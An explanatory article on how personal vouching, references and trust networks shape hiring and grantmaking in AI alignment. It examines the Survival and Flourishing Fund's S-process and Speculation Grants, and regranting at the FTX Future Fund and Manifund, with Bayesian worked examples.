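# Vouching, references and trust networks in AI alignment hiring and grantmaking

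## Why a small field relies on personal recommendation

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, and keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers security, policy and the training of newcomers. Outside the AI companies, donors pay for much of the work, and many of them have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to find where money and careers do the most good. Funders, employers and applicants often know one another or have friends in common, and a trusted person's opinion of an applicant can decide who gets a grant or a job.

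A *vouch* is one person's statement, made at some risk to their own reputation, that another person is able or trustworthy. In a *reference check*, an employer or funder questions people who have worked with an applicant. Listed references are people the applicant named. An informal reference comes from someone the applicant did not name, and the applicant often never learns of it. A *referral*, in which an insider suggests that an employer or funder consider someone, is a weaker commitment than a vouch. A *vouching chain* forms when one funder backs someone because another funder did, the other funder had relied on an adviser, and nobody in the chain did much new checking. The usual alternative is formal review, in which a panel or several reviewers assess applications under common criteria.

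### Who funds and who hires

Manifund, a platform where applicants post funding proposals publicly, keeps a running list of the field's funders. These estimates are from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of 1 November 2026. The staff figures count only work on AI safety.

| Funder | Expected giving, 2026 | Full-time staff | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 75 | no |
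| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 3 | no |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | 18 | no |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | 11 | no |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | 12 | no |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | 10 | yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | 2 | yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | 1 | no |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | 2 | no |
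| BlueDot Impact | $11 million | 1 | yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | $10 million | 2 | yes |
| Manifund | $8 million | 2 | yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $4 million | 1 | yes |

Funders marked "no" account for roughly 92% of the money in the second column. That figure overstates how closed the field is, because some dollars appear twice and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and by far the largest funder) runs open calls on set subjects. Still, most of Coefficient's grants start from its own research, Macroscopic doesn't answer most proposals, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests.

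Funders that seek out projects often look among people they already know. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), told a new grantmaker that most great ideas come from one's network. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* describes a common routine in which a grantmaker thinks up a project and then searches their own contacts for someone to start it. Coefficient is a partial exception, since it credits much of its success in launching new organisations to founders from outside its immediate circle.

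The field's employers are AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and a few government institutes. Nobody has a good count of the people they employ for this work; one recent guess was about 1,400, which a Coefficient grantmaker thought too low. Newcomers usually enter through fellowships, which pair them with a mentor for some months. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and reviewers have very little time for each application. Openings for generalists (operations staff and programme managers) seem to draw hundreds of candidates, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Personal connections look like the most promising way into these jobs.

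### The load on evaluators

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants, a recurring programme that covers fields from asteroid detection to AI policy. His post *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reported 654 applications and 42 awards. He turned down some good ideas for lack of money, some because of complicated conflicts of interest, and some because his team could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Spending an hour on each application would take about sixteen forty-hour weeks, and an hour is little time to assess a proposal in an unfamiliar science.

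Grantmakers lack time, but their lack of expertise is the bigger problem. Astral Codex Ten's *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, Alexander's 2022 account of an earlier round, describes how he was unable to compare a search for new antibiotics with a study of gender norms across cultures, and recruited people who knew more. The ratings of the five members of his biology committee correlated with one another at 0.55, while his own guesses correlated with theirs at 0.15, so the members knew something real about the proposals that he did not. He found them through personal contact: an ex-girlfriend in biotech, two of her friends, a regular commenter on the blog and a woman he had once met at a party. They turned out to be good. He was less lucky two years later, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* that he sometimes could not find anyone to confirm that an applicant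 was legitimate. He passed on several AI alignment proposals because he could not fully evaluate them.

Coefficient's professional staff report the same trouble on a larger scale. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected a new colleague to move more than $30 million in a first year, and warned that without such people the money would go unspent. One reader asked why Coefficient couldn't work like the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose part-time evaluators, called Recommenders, investigate for a month or two and then move millions. Another asked why Coefficient did not simply lower its bar for rigour. Muehlhauser replied that his team could not re-examine every grantee every few months, and that most new staff time would go into the slow work of designing projects and finding founders. The shortage is therefore partly the result of a choice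 about how thoroughly to investigate. But a funder that investigates less needs some other basis for its decisions, and another person's judgment is usually the easiest to get.

Formal review can cope with this volume if someone pays for it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its Alignment Project. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its staff assessed every submission against five criteria and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 won funding. One criterion was each applicant team's capability, so even this process required judging people as well as plans.

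### What a vouch can add

A referee's most valuable contribution is private knowledge of the candidate. Senior researchers who could supervise juniors are scarce, so employers look for people who can work without much supervision. A CV hardly shows that trait and an interview gives only a glimpse of it, but a former supervisor has had months to see whether the candidate has it. Even the best formal assessment methods correlate only moderately with later performance, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes, so a referee's knowledge could add a lot.

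Referees who expect to recommend people to the same funder again also have a reason to be careful, because a bad recommendation now would make the funder trust their later ones less. Someone who vouches only once, to a stranger, risks almost nothing. The incentive also works only if the funder remembers who recommended whom and finds out how it went.

Hiring through personal connections is also faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his team Dovetail, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that when a random person applies, "now I have to vet you"; with someone he already knows, a message is enough. Many people in the field expect AI to bring drastic change within a decade, so a delay of weeks matters to them.

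Manifund's *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* (2026) lists social vouching as one way to build trust between people with money and people with judgment. It also predicts that trust will limit how fast the coming wave of donations can go out. AI safety began with a lot of mutual trust because it was small, odd and socially interwoven, but the essay concedes that this "probably won't scale".

### What can spoil it

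Friendship is an obvious source of bias in recommendations, and it is common in the field. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient, found it hard to imagine a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. *EA is too reliant on personal connections* (2022) asks how many physicists share a house with the person who evaluates their government grant. It argues that people notice fewer faults in those they like and find it harder to mention the ones they do notice. Funders can handle clear conflicts of interest. For example, Alexander stepped back from an application by someone he had recently dated, and in 2025 he brought in an outside funder for grants to two of his own evaluators. Praise for a friend's former flatmate is harder to police because nobody records it as a conflict.

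Some referees are just generous. Alexander was astonished to receive a biology project with George Church, the famous Harvard geneticist, as its adviser, and then he received two more. A committee member who had worked for Church explained that Church has many students, is extremely nice and is bad at saying no.

Self-interest can influence even sincere praise, since an adviser or early backer gains when a project finds further funding. Payment can have the same effect. Lightcone Commons adds a fee of 2% of the grants for its evaluators, and Manifund admits that paying people a percentage may encourage them to recommend more spending.

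The narrow circle does a different kind of damage to people outside it. An excellent researcher in Nairobi or Kraków whom no referee has met gets no vouch, good or bad. People inside the circle have an insider advantage, meaning a better chance of selection because the selectors know them, whether or not they merit it.

### How much praise is worth

A small calculation puts sizes on these effects. Suppose one applicant in ten is excellent, and a referee who knows them all praises 80% of the excellent ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 applicants, the referee praises 8 of the 10 excellent ones and 18 of the other 90. That makes 26 people with praise, of whom 8 are excellent. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses the same thing as

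P(excellent | praise) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

Praise from a quite discerning referee has tripled the applicant's chances, and the applicant is still more likely than not to be ordinary.

The effect of additional referees is easier to calculate with odds. The applicant's odds of being excellent start at 1 to 9. Excellent applicants are four times as likely to be praised as others (80% against 20%), so one referee's praise raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Praise from a second referee of the same quality raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%, but only if the two are independent, meaning that among equally good applicants one referee's answer gives no clue to the other's. If the second referee merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 31%. If the second repeats the first half the time and judges independently the other half, praise from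 both raises it to 40%, which is much closer to the result for one referee than for two independent ones.

A more lenient referee might praise 90% of excellent applicants and 60% of the rest. That praise multiplies the odds by only one and a half, raising the chance that an applicant is excellent from 10% to about 14%. If either this referee or the stricter one declines to praise an applicant, the chance falls to just under 3%. A funder therefore needs to know how freely a referee vouches for people. Alexander learned this about Church from someone who had worked in Church's laboratory.

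In a field this size, it is hard to avoid *correlated vouches*, recommendations that look independent but rest on the same evidence or on one another. Some people evaluate for more than one programme, so an applicant could win approval from two programmes by impressing one person. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Commons and is one of its evaluators, also judged AI proposals for ACX Grants in 2025, as did Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient. Alexander and the head of the Transformative AI Fund both evaluate for Lightcone Commons.

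Reviewers also read each other's assessments. In a July 2026 comment on the announcement *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), Ethan Cole worried that reviewers would anchor on the first few comments or on recognisable names, and proposed collecting their initial views in private. Matt Brooks, who built the site, replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for that round. The round funded 33 of 581 applications.

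Endorsements can also build on one another over time. Some applicants told Alexander that the billionaire Patrick Collison had already given them money, and he admits that this moved them to the top of the pile, though he tried to judge them afresh. Others asked him for any amount so they could tell a richer funder that he supported them. He saw that an applicant approved by two grantmakers could win over a third and then approach a fourth with three endorsements, even though the third grantmaker may have simply trusted the first two.

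### Ability, research judgment and honesty

The calculation does not specify what "excellent" means. A vouch may concern ability (whether the candidate can build the experiment), research judgment (whether she chooses questions worth testing) or honesty (whether she will report a result that undermines her project). A manager who has watched someone write code for a year has strong evidence of ability, some evidence of judgment and very little of honesty, because an honest programmer and a dishonest one can hand in the same code. The manager's praise might multiply the odds that she is able by four, and the odds that she is honest by barely more than one. Listeners seldom make that adjustment, partly because general praise such as "she's great" doesn't say which quality is meant.

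One of Alexander's biology projects shows how much a sound recommendation can leave out. His committee had approved the science but had not assessed the team. Then a friend who invested in start-ups asked why the team's former incubator, known for funding its teams well, was not funding them this time, and why an impressive executive no longer appeared in the recent reports. Nobody had established that anything was wrong.

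Personal connection most easily stands in for evidence when employers judge honesty and shared values. *EA is too reliant on personal connections* observes that an employer will more quickly trust a friend, or a friend's friend, to share their values in decisions where the stakes are high and feedback is slow. Employers get used to assuming shared values and run the organisation accordingly, which leaves it poorly protected when someone without those values joins.

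## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* puts the total since 2019 at more than $152 million. SFF's dozen or so Recommenders say how they would spend the money, and they don't have to agree. SFF's method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"), turns each Recommender's opinion into numbers, and a program calculates the grants from them.

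### From opinions to grants

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter mostly about AI, gives the fullest inside account of a round in *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. He was one of six Recommenders in the second half of 2021, when the group directed $9.6 million.

Tallinn first chose candidates he thought would be good recommenders. He then used rules of thumb and a random draw to choose the final group, aiming for varied views and a mix of new and returning recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes a similar process for 2026, in which its organisers and the funder draw up a list together and invite people from it.

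The Recommenders looked through the list of applicants and declared their conflicts of interest, then voted on each declaration at their first meeting. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but had to stay out of the discussion and couldn't give it money. Any other Recommender could still fund the applicant, which limited the harm to its chances.

For each applicant, every Recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars after which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those points. The default shape was a straight line. If the first dollar has value v and the last useful dollar is number L, then dollar number x is worth

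v × (1 − x/L).

Suppose a Recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 10 and has other applicants who offer 4 per dollar. If the applicant can use $200,000, the value of another dollar falls to 4 at $120,000, and the Recommender stops there. If the applicant had made a plausible case for $400,000, it would have received $240,000, even if no one thought better of its work. Mowshowitz noticed this and told future applicants to ask for a lot of money. A Recommender could change the shape of the value curve to compensate, but he thought that came close to misreporting.

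The group held four long meetings. Between meetings, Recommenders interviewed and researched applicants, and the software showed where Recommenders disagreed most. They could revise their numbers until the end of the last scheduled meeting. Everyone's list included an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round.

Tallinn drew the same sort of curve for each Recommender, showing how much he valued the first dollar that person directed and how quickly the value fell as they directed more. In 2021 the most trusted Recommender ended up with about twice as much to give as the least trusted. The program then handed out the budget in steps of $1,000. At each step, a Recommender's share went to the applicant that Recommender valued most, given what each applicant already had.

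Oliver Habryka, who built the S-process with SFF and was a Recommender in the same round, thinks it matters that the funder decides last. In Chen's *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a mid-2026 conversation, he explained that a funder can read everyone's reasoning and see which grants an extra million dollars would produce before deciding how much to give and through whom.

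### A worked example

Suppose Recommenders A, B and C have $100,000 each. For simplicity, assume that every dollar given to an applicant is equally valuable until the applicant has all it can use. The table shows how the three recommenders value applicants P, Q and R, and where the $300,000 goes under the S-process and under a panel that ranks applicants by average score.

| Applicant | Can use | A | B | C | Average | S-process gives | Averaging gives |
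|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $100,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Q | $200,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| R | $100,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | $0 | $100,000 |

At each turn A gives $1,000 to P, while B and C give $1,000 each to Q. After 100 turns P and Q are fully funded and the money is gone. R gets nothing, though all three Recommenders quite like it. If their scores were averaged instead, P would come last with a 3, so the money would fully fund Q and then R.

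The two methods differ only in whether $100,000 goes to P or R. Everyone agrees that R is worth 4 per dollar, while P is worth 9 if A is right and nothing if B and C are. P is therefore the better bet if the chance that A is right exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. If A had valued P at 20, any chance above one in five would have been enough. The S-process makes most sense for projects with a large possible payoff that only one Recommender can see.

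Recommenders also have an incentive to misreport their values. Suppose A values Q at 10, slightly more than P. If A enters that honestly, all three pay into Q until it is fully funded, at about $67,000 each. A then has about $33,000 left for P, and B and C spend their combined remaining $67,000 on R. But if A pretends to care little for Q, B and C will fully fund it anyway, and A can put the whole $100,000 into P. Habryka described this trick and wants the funder to look out for it before setting the final weights. Mowshowitz saw many opportunities for this kind of manipulation in 2021 and believed his group mostly resisted them.

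Strong opposition also has little effect. The grants in the table would be the same if B and C thought P was dangerous rather than useless, because they would give it nothing either way. Mowshowitz wanted Recommenders to be able to enter negative numbers that everyone could see. When his round began, a single objector could keep a grant off the public list but could not stop the money. The group unanimously gave up that right, partly because anyone who didn't use it would seem to endorse every grant.

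### Why one enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) states that the system generally favours "funding things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". This suits a field where one Recommender may know an applicant's work well while the others have only read a form. Averaging their views would give too little weight to what that person knows and would favour projects to which nobody objects.

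Letting any one Recommender back a project also raises the risk of funding bad ones. Suppose each of twelve Recommenders would be enthusiastic about 20% of excellent applicants and 5% of the rest. Enthusiasm from a particular Recommender then multiplies the odds that an applicant is excellent by four, as the discerning referee's praise did in the earlier calculation. If the twelve judge independently, an excellent applicant has a 93% chance of enthusing at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹²), but any other applicant has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²). Knowing only that somebody was enthusiastic therefore multiplies the odds by about two. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse, in which a group whose members can each act alone does whatever its most mistaken member favours.

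A limited budget disciplines Recommenders, since one who backs P gives up the chance to back something else, while a referee can praise ten people without giving anything up. This discipline weakens when there is too much money. Mowshowitz reported that any one of the 2021 Recommenders, given the whole budget, would have handed a substantial part of it back. It was then mostly enough for an applicant to persuade one Recommender, even an unenthusiastic one, that a grant would be better than nothing.

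### The first gate: Speculation Grants

An application normally needs a Speculation Grant before Recommenders have to consider it. This is a faster award that one trusted person, called a Speculator, can approve. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, who can stay anonymous. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, counted about 40 Speculators with roughly $20 million between them, 18 of whom had made their names public. Those 18 include Habryka, Mowshowitz and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* notes that individuals choose these grants, with no committee to represent the fund's values.

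According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Applications usually need one of these grants to reach the Recommenders, so the figure doesn't show an applicant's chance of getting one. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, Speculators approve 100, and Recommenders choose to evaluate four others, which SFF allows but says is rare. Then 96% of the evaluated applications have a Speculation Grant, but nearly 90% of all applications are never evaluated.

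SFF keeps a record of how each Speculator's choices turn out, so vouching for a poor grant can reduce a Speculator's later influence. In SFF's own example, a Speculator called Alice starts with a budget of $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. In the next round, the Recommenders estimate the grant's value relative to the best dollar Tallinn gives. If they value it at $33,000 on that scale, and Tallinn has set aside enough to repay Speculators at three to one, SFF adds $99,000 to her budget, bringing it to $249,000. If they valued it at only $10,000, she would finish with $180,000. The budget measures only how far SFF will follow Alice's advice, and none of the money is her own.

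The weakness is that Alice's score depends on the opinions of the next Recommenders, who usually give them long before anyone knows what the Beta Institute achieved. A Speculator can do well by guessing what other insiders will like. At least five of the nine people who made their names public as Recommenders in 2025 were also on the Speculator list. SFF removes Alice's own valuations when it scores her grants, but keeps those of her colleagues.

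Speculators and Recommenders sometimes disagree sharply. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a Speculation Grant of $260,000 to the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for which the round recommended $53,000. A year later the institute received $235,000 from Speculators, and the round recommended $85,000. When the Speculation Grant is larger, the recipient keeps all of it. SFF lets Speculators fund things the S-process is unlikely to value, but they get a smaller budget later if they do. At least one Speculator evidently thought the institute was worth that reduction.

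SFF's organisers can overrule everyone else involved. Habryka said that in 2026 SFF suddenly blocked Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations, about 25 of which had expected money. He guessed that the delayed grants totalled between $3 million and $10 million. He was planning a competing funding platform at the time, so he had reason to stress SFF's faults. Still, a rule of this kind would override any Speculator's vouch, however well informed.

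### The 2025 round

Twelve Recommenders took part in 2025, three of them anonymously. They recommended $34.33 million, above the $10 million to $20 million SFF had expected. Since 2024 SFF has divided its Recommenders into a Main Track and two specialised tracks. The Freedom Track is for finding ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track is for finding ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. SFF also added a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose valuations are the average of everyone else's.

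| Source of recommendation | People | 2024 | 2025 | SFF's estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $11.78 million | $14.97 million | $6–12 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29 million | $13.99 million | $2–4 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26 million | $1.80 million | $2–4 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $1.69 million | $3.58 million | none |

The three people on the Freedom Track directed almost as much money as the six on the Main Track, and nearly eight times as much as the three on the Fairness Track. But Recommenders, including those on the Freedom Track, supported work outside their track's theme so often that SFF calls the distinction less meaningful for that year. Since Tallinn decides how far to defer to each Recommender, the split mainly shows whose judgment he trusted with large sums.

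Two grants show how support from a few enthusiasts can differ from support based on the average. MIRI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, was to receive $1.607 million, with $1.561 million from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. FAR AI, a research non-profit, was to receive $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. FAR AI seems to have had moderate support from many people, while MIRI had strong support from one, two or three. The Synthetic Mean Recommender may have given MIRI nothing because the Freedom Track's money had already taken it past the point where the average Recommender valued another dollar, rather than because the average Recommender disliked it. About 30 of the nearly 90 recommendations on the list were funded entirely by a single track.

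MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were both Main Track Recommenders that year. If the 2021 conflict rule still applied, neither could have funded MIRI, and nearly all of its money came from another track. But the Recommenders who funded it took part in the same round as Soares and Bourgon. Recusal still allows Recommenders to fund each other's organisations.

Part of SFF's funding now depends on the recipient raising money elsewhere. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total consisted of matching pledges from Tallinn. MIRI, for example, had to raise $1.392 million from other donors by the end of 2025 to receive the same amount from him. Matching tests a Recommender's enthusiasm against the opinions of donors outside the round, provided those donors decide independently.

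Some other donors probably rely on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). To guide them, SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the results of rerunning the simulation with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, would have received another $220,000 in the smaller simulation and $1.21 million in the larger. The list saves donors a lot of work, but two donors who both back METR may be relying on the same dozen opinions, in which case their vouches are correlated.

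### The 2026 rounds

For 2026, SFF kept the three tracks and added theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, which covers technologies for improving human bodies and minds. It planned to spend $2 million to $4 million on each theme, out of $20 million to $40 million in all. It expected to announce the main results in September and the theme results by the end of November. In November, Manifund estimated SFF's giving for the year at $64 million, well above SFF's planned range, and SFF has exceeded its estimates before.

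SFF chose the themes to move away from its usual recipients. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the previous year's money went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. In the main round, every Recommender can evaluate every eligible application. Each theme round has its own Recommenders, who have experience of the subject and consider only applications for that theme, so a climate engineer's proposal should reach someone who can judge the engineering. SFF also asked the public to suggest people to invite and networks in which to look for them.

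The application usually still has to get past a Speculator first, however, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it has no specialised Speculators for the theme rounds. Most of the 18 Speculators whose names were public in 2025 work on AI. Unless a climate Recommender adds the application directly, which is rare, the engineer has to convince someone who may know nothing about carbon capture. Speculators can move an application into a theme round if they think it has a better chance there, which helps applicants who chose the wrong round.

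In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) created an Initiative Committee to make grants without proposals or applications, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The committee could find good people who would never think of applying to SFF, but only if its members hear of them. SFF recommends the S-process and Speculation Grants for anyone with a project to propose.

### Mowshowitz on insiders

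SFF has no formal tie to effective altruism, and Mowshowitz doesn't consider himself an effective altruist. He was dismayed that most of the 2021 money went to applicants whose titles explicitly linked them to the movement. His tips for getting funded included "Associate with insiders without generating clear conflicts of interest".

He thought insiders had an advantage even before they applied, because they knew that SFF existed and what its Recommenders wanted to hear. None of the six Recommenders had time to investigate every plausible applicant, so it helped a great deal if one of them knew the people involved or trusted someone who did. Recommenders were also more comfortable with insiders, and gave an organisation with credible ties to the movement the benefit of the doubt, assuming that its staff would avoid causing harm or embarrassment.

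Mowshowitz wrote that much of the support for Ought, which was building AI tools for research, seemed to come from Recommenders who knew the people there. He didn't know them, and he suspected at first that the project would do harm. He turned down another applicant, PrivateARPA, and later worried that he had relied too much on other people's impressions. He also brought in an applicant, Emergent Ventures India, after realising that he was allowed to. He wrote that some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants on remarkably little basis.

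A close tie to a Recommender could hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from the application by Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka leads, and he believed this cost it a decent amount of money. An applicant did best if the Recommenders knew and respected it but had no tie to it that they had to declare.

This is the account of one participant, who already had strong objections to effective altruism. He praised his fellow Recommenders' honesty and effort. He had no figures comparing how insiders and outsiders of similar quality fared, and some insiders may have won funding because they were better. His complaint about time is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on his view of the movement.

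### Has SFF become more open?

SFF tells applicants that its Recommenders change from round to round, so a second application will probably meet different people. The published names only partly support this. None of the three Main Track Recommenders named in 2024, who included Scott Alexander of ACX Grants, was among the four named in 2025. But the Freedom Track's two named Recommenders, Nell Watson and Mowshowitz, were the same in both years, while that track's recommendations more than quadrupled. Irene Solaiman also returned, on the Fairness Track. Other Recommenders were anonymous, so it is unclear how many of them returned.

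Tallinn and the organisers twice invited Mowshowitz back after he had publicly criticised their process at great length, and he accepted. SFF evidently does not shut out its critics. But the most prominent critic of insider advantage is now a repeat Recommender and a Speculator, so he is about as much of an insider as anyone at SFF.

The specialised tracks brought in different recipients. In 2024 the Fairness Track supplied all of SFF's money for university research groups at Brown, Berkeley and Rhode Island. The share of recommended money it directed fell from about 12% that year to 5% in 2025, so SFF consulted a wider range of people but gave some of them little money to allocate.

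SFF's published results help outsiders learn what it likes. They list how much each track gave to each organisation and mark with an asterisk the grants that some Recommenders disowned. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company that was to receive $667,000 in 2025, has two asterisks, which means at least two Recommenders objected. The results don't show amounts by Recommender or give reasons. Recommenders may publish their own valuations, as long as they protect anonymous colleagues' identities and applicants' privacy.

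Knowing how to apply remains an advantage. Habryka said he had tried for years to simplify the application and failed. Applicants have to give overlapping answers in several places, and can lose the grant by leaving a part out. Austin Chen, who co-founded and runs the grantmaking platform Manifund and has applied to SFF himself, called the application the most complicated he had ever seen. He also hadn't realised that a good project could get perhaps $50,000 quickly from a Speculator. If he didn't know this, a researcher with no friends in the field is unlikely to.

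### Outcomes

SFF's records show whom the Recommenders trusted, but contain much less evidence of whether they were right. The only routine score in the system is the adjustment of Speculators' budgets, which compares one set of opinions with another. A bad grant may be discovered only by accident, or after a dispute such as the one over Nonlinear, an organisation SFF had funded.

To test whether lone enthusiasts deserve their power, someone would have to compare past grants that one Recommender pushed through with those that the average Recommender favoured. The judges should have taken no part in the original round and should not know which group each grant belongs to. SFF already has most of the data, since it keeps every Recommender's valuations and ran a Synthetic Mean Recommender in both 2024 and 2025. It would be harder to trace the applicants who narrowly missed out, including those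 whom no Speculator approved. Without them, a study could show that SFF's grantees did well, but not that its Recommenders had chosen better than a formal review would have.

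## Regranting at the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

In regranting, a donor or fund gives several people a budget each, and each of these *regrantors* decides alone what to support. A host organisation checks the grant for obvious problems and sends the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders, by contrast, discuss applicants for weeks before a program divides the money. As a regrantor, a researcher who thinks highly of a former student can fund the student's next project herself instead of having to persuade a grantmaker.

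The Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made regranting well known in 2022. Manifund has run a smaller and far more public version since 2023.

### Budgets, checks and pay

When it announced the programme, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it wanted regrantors with good ideas that its own staff were likely to miss. It favoured people without easy access to money and warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget. Regrantors had to find projects, deal with the recipients and take responsibility for the quality of their choices.

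In *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, Nick Beckstead (2022) listed the checks that followed. A staff member looked for warning signs and, where necessary, asked colleagues about legal risk, bad publicity, harm to the community or interference with other funders. Technical experts read some proposals. A second staff member had to endorse the grant, and someone else gave final approval. For regrants, the staff mainly checked for possible harm and largely left judging merit to the regrantor.

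The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had started. This rewarded regrantors for guessing what the staff would like, much as SFF's scoring rewards Speculators for guessing what Recommenders will like. Regrantors who made good grants could get more money to regrant, and unspent budgets expired after six months.

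Manifund changed several of these rules, partly because its co-founder Austin Chen suspected that the Future Fund's pay had created bad incentives and looked bad.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical budget | $100,000 to a few million dollars | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Host's checks | harm, conflicts of interest, legal fit | legitimacy, legality, fit with its mission |
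| Speed | approval usually within 72 hours | money can arrive in under a week |
| Pay for regrantors | by volume and quality | none at launch |
| Regrantors' names | secret | public |

Manifund can veto any grant but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor. It even lets regrantors fund their own projects, with more scrutiny.

### The 2022 trial

The Future Fund began with about 20 regrantors in late February 2022. In early April it expanded to more than 100 and added more than 60 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form and received some deference from the staff. The fund assigned these roles partly at random, which let it try several versions of the programme and made being left out less of an insult.

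By mid-June 2022, the regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, out of more than $100 million set aside for them. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead et al., 2022) compared regranting with the fund's two other ways of giving.

| Method | Grants | Total | Average grant | Total for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $391,000 | $5 million |
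| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | $5 million |

Most of the money went to a few large regrants. Eleven regrants of at least $500,000 totaled $23 million, while 110 regrants of under $50,000 totaled $2 million. The largest, $5 million, went to Ought, which SFF Recommenders had also supported. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while others had used up their budgets and received more.

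The fund's favourite example of speed was a $175,000 grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley whom the regrantor apparently didn't know. The regrantor came across Leach's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm.

Beckstead and colleagues thought that they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects. They also estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. On that estimate, they relied heavily on regrantors' judgment for only about $6 million. If both estimates are right, the regrantors were mostly useful for referrals, which the fund could have got without giving anyone a budget. However, the fund also tried a public form for recommending grants,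 and closed it because it produced so little. People may look harder for projects when they have money to give away.

### The open call and the value of an hour

The open call ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. Two people read each application, and two or more outside experts usually read the ones the fund went on to support. The first reviewer gave about a fifth of the applications at least 6 out of 10, and roughly 60 of the 69 funded applications came from that fifth. The staff still spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

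The Future Fund's staff concluded that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar granted as the open call did. Dominik Peters asked in a comment on the update whether the value-per-hour figure included the regrantors' hours, and nobody from the fund replied.

Counting the regrantors' time could reverse the result. Staff might have spent 10 hours on every $1 million of regrants and 20 hours on every $1 million from the open call. If regrantors spent another 15 hours finding and assessing the projects, regranting would have taken 25 hours in all, more than the open call. But as Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out, an open call takes more of the applicants' time. If 1,700 people each spent five hours applying, that would be 8,500 hours, about 96% of them spent on applications that failed.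 Cotton-Barratt didn't think an applicant's hour should count the same as a grantmaker's, and doubted that anyone could make a clean comparison.

"Value" is the softer half of the estimate. It was the staff's own impression, a few months in, of projects that had barely begun.

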